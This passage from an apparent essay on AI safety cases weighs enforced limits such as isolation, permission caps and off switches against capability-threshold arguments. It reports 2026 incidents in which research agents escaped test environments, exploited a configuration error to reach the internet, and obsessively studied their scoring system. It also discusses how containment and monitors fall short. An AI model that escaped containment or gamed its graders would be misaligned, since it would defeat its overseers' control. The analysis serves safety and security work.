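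Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, is more hopeful. He thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligence is safe, and perhaps more than 95% with a couple of years of careful research. They would start with a system they trust on a limited range of tasks, have it develop and vouch for a more capable one, and repeat the process. If each of ten such steps were 99% reliable, the chain would be about 90% reliable. Even 95% confidence leaves a risk twenty times Greenblatt's limit, and Clymer doesn't expect high assurance against extinction-level risks within five years.

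A better answer to Greenblatt is that many useful safety cases are much narrower. Nobody has to rule out scheming to show that a payments agent can't lose more than $8,000, because the argument holds even if the model is scheming. His argument still applies to AI that does a company's research and to weights that a powerful state wants to steal, but enforced limits don't bound the harm there either.

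### Is better security enough?

People who work on AI and security disagreed about the incidents of 2026. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, says in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that his team saw similar breakouts in 2019 and that AI companies' "fear-mongering" makes practitioners roll their eyes. He and Evan Peña of Armadin, another security company, advise treating agents like insider threats by limiting their permissions and logging every move.

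Other experts also blamed the set-up. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard says the test environment did not appear to be well isolated or well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thinks OpenAI should probably have physically disconnected it. But he also says models have become capable enough for such failures to affect real systems.

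Sancho (2026) argues in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* that capability alone is becoming a less useful measure of risk, and that organisations should control what an agent can access and with which permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further and calls controls based on predicting a model's behaviour "the wrong approach entirely".

Ajeya Cotra of METR disagrees. She and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She says agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for holes if they have the same motives. She was surprised by how obsessively these agents studied the system that scored them, even after they had found the answers. Cotra wants research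 into training models that aren't motivated to cheat, and she wants minimum standards for every company.

A later incident supports both sides. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its research environments, but on 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. Configuration errors are among the most ordinary security failures, and OpenAI missed this one during weeks of expensive work, even though it had strong reason to look for it.

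In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Cotra's warning applies to any barrier that engineers trust because nobody has broken it yet, but not to a computer with no network cable. So the security experts are right that some tests could have been far safer in July. But large-scale AI research needs software packages, thousands of connected computers and a way to get results out, and each of these makes the boundary harder to verify. For that work, Cotra is probably right that better security won't be enough, though her remedy depends on a trustworthiness argument.

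### Combined designs

Developers already use both approaches together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers: training models to behave as intended, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. It relies more on the model's training and on classifiers when employees start to use the model in their work, and more still when the public does. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each of these steps.

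The off switch comes closest to passing the replacement test. It works on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into each program. If the switch's control system becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops. The network barriers could also support a claim about every model if somebody verified them fully. OpenAI doesn't claim that they are unbreakable. It tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to get out, which doesn't show what the next model could do.

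The classifiers, the monitoring and the model's training all fail the test. The part of OpenAI's argument that could hold for any model is therefore larger when a model is confined to research than when millions of people use it.

OpenAI's stages resemble a design in which strict limits are the default and the developer loosens them only on evidence. The effect on the safety case depends on how the limit changes. If a company doubles the payments agent's burst allowance and daily refill after a good year, H rises from $8,000 to $16,000, and the new figure still holds for every model. The year's record is evidence only that the larger loss is unlikely. If the company removes the limit, as OpenAI does when it takes a model out of isolation, H no longer exists, and the whole argument depends on the premise that the tests would have revealed a dangerous model.

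Another design uses thresholds to decide how much verification a limit needs. A weak model might run in a tested container, a stronger one on a verified kernel and the strongest on a physically separate machine. OpenAI's decision in August to apply its strictest security to work with Astra and to all cyber-related work follows the same logic. Using thresholds saves money, but it assumes that a model below the threshold can't break the weaker barrier.

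The developer can make that assumption safer by skipping the measurement and assuming the worse result. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that the company was planning as if new models could pose a "high" risk. This is a precautionary approach like Anthropic's, and the developer still has to know that the model isn't Critical.

The third option is to estimate capability only for harms that no limit can bound, such as those from advice and stolen weights. Testers could stop checking whether a model can plan a theft from a capped account and instead check whether it can help somebody make a weapon. The remaining premises are the hardest to test, but there are fewer of them. This looks like the best use of scarce testing effort, if somebody has checked the limits on every harm the testers skip.

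The table compares the two arguments in each situation and gives the capability premise that remains when a developer combines them.

| Situation | Enforced limits | Capability threshold | How failure would show | Capability premise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in ability | Same ceiling, if the trusted base holds | Safe only if tests catch the jump | A loss above H, or an accident before the next test | The new model can't break unverified parts of the trusted base |
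| Industrial agent | Harm stays within a calculated range | Little bearing on local harm | A bad reading in the daily sample | None, if every premise passes the replacement test |
| Public chatbot | No useful ceiling on free text | Safe if the model gives too little help | An arrest or an attack, perhaps years later | The model can't give serious help past the safeguards |
| Stolen or open weights | Only limits enforced by others remain | Safe if the model stays below the threshold for as long as people use it | Misuse elsewhere, or no sign at all | No later tools or training will make the model dangerous |
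| Research agent | Protects chosen assets, not the research itself | Safe if the model can't do harm unnoticed | A missing file at once, a hidden flaw much later | The model can't hide sabotage from reviewers |
| Many copies | One ceiling for the group, if all copies share the limit | Safe if tests cover the group as well as one copy | A group total above the shared limit, or an incident | The group can't break unverified barriers together |
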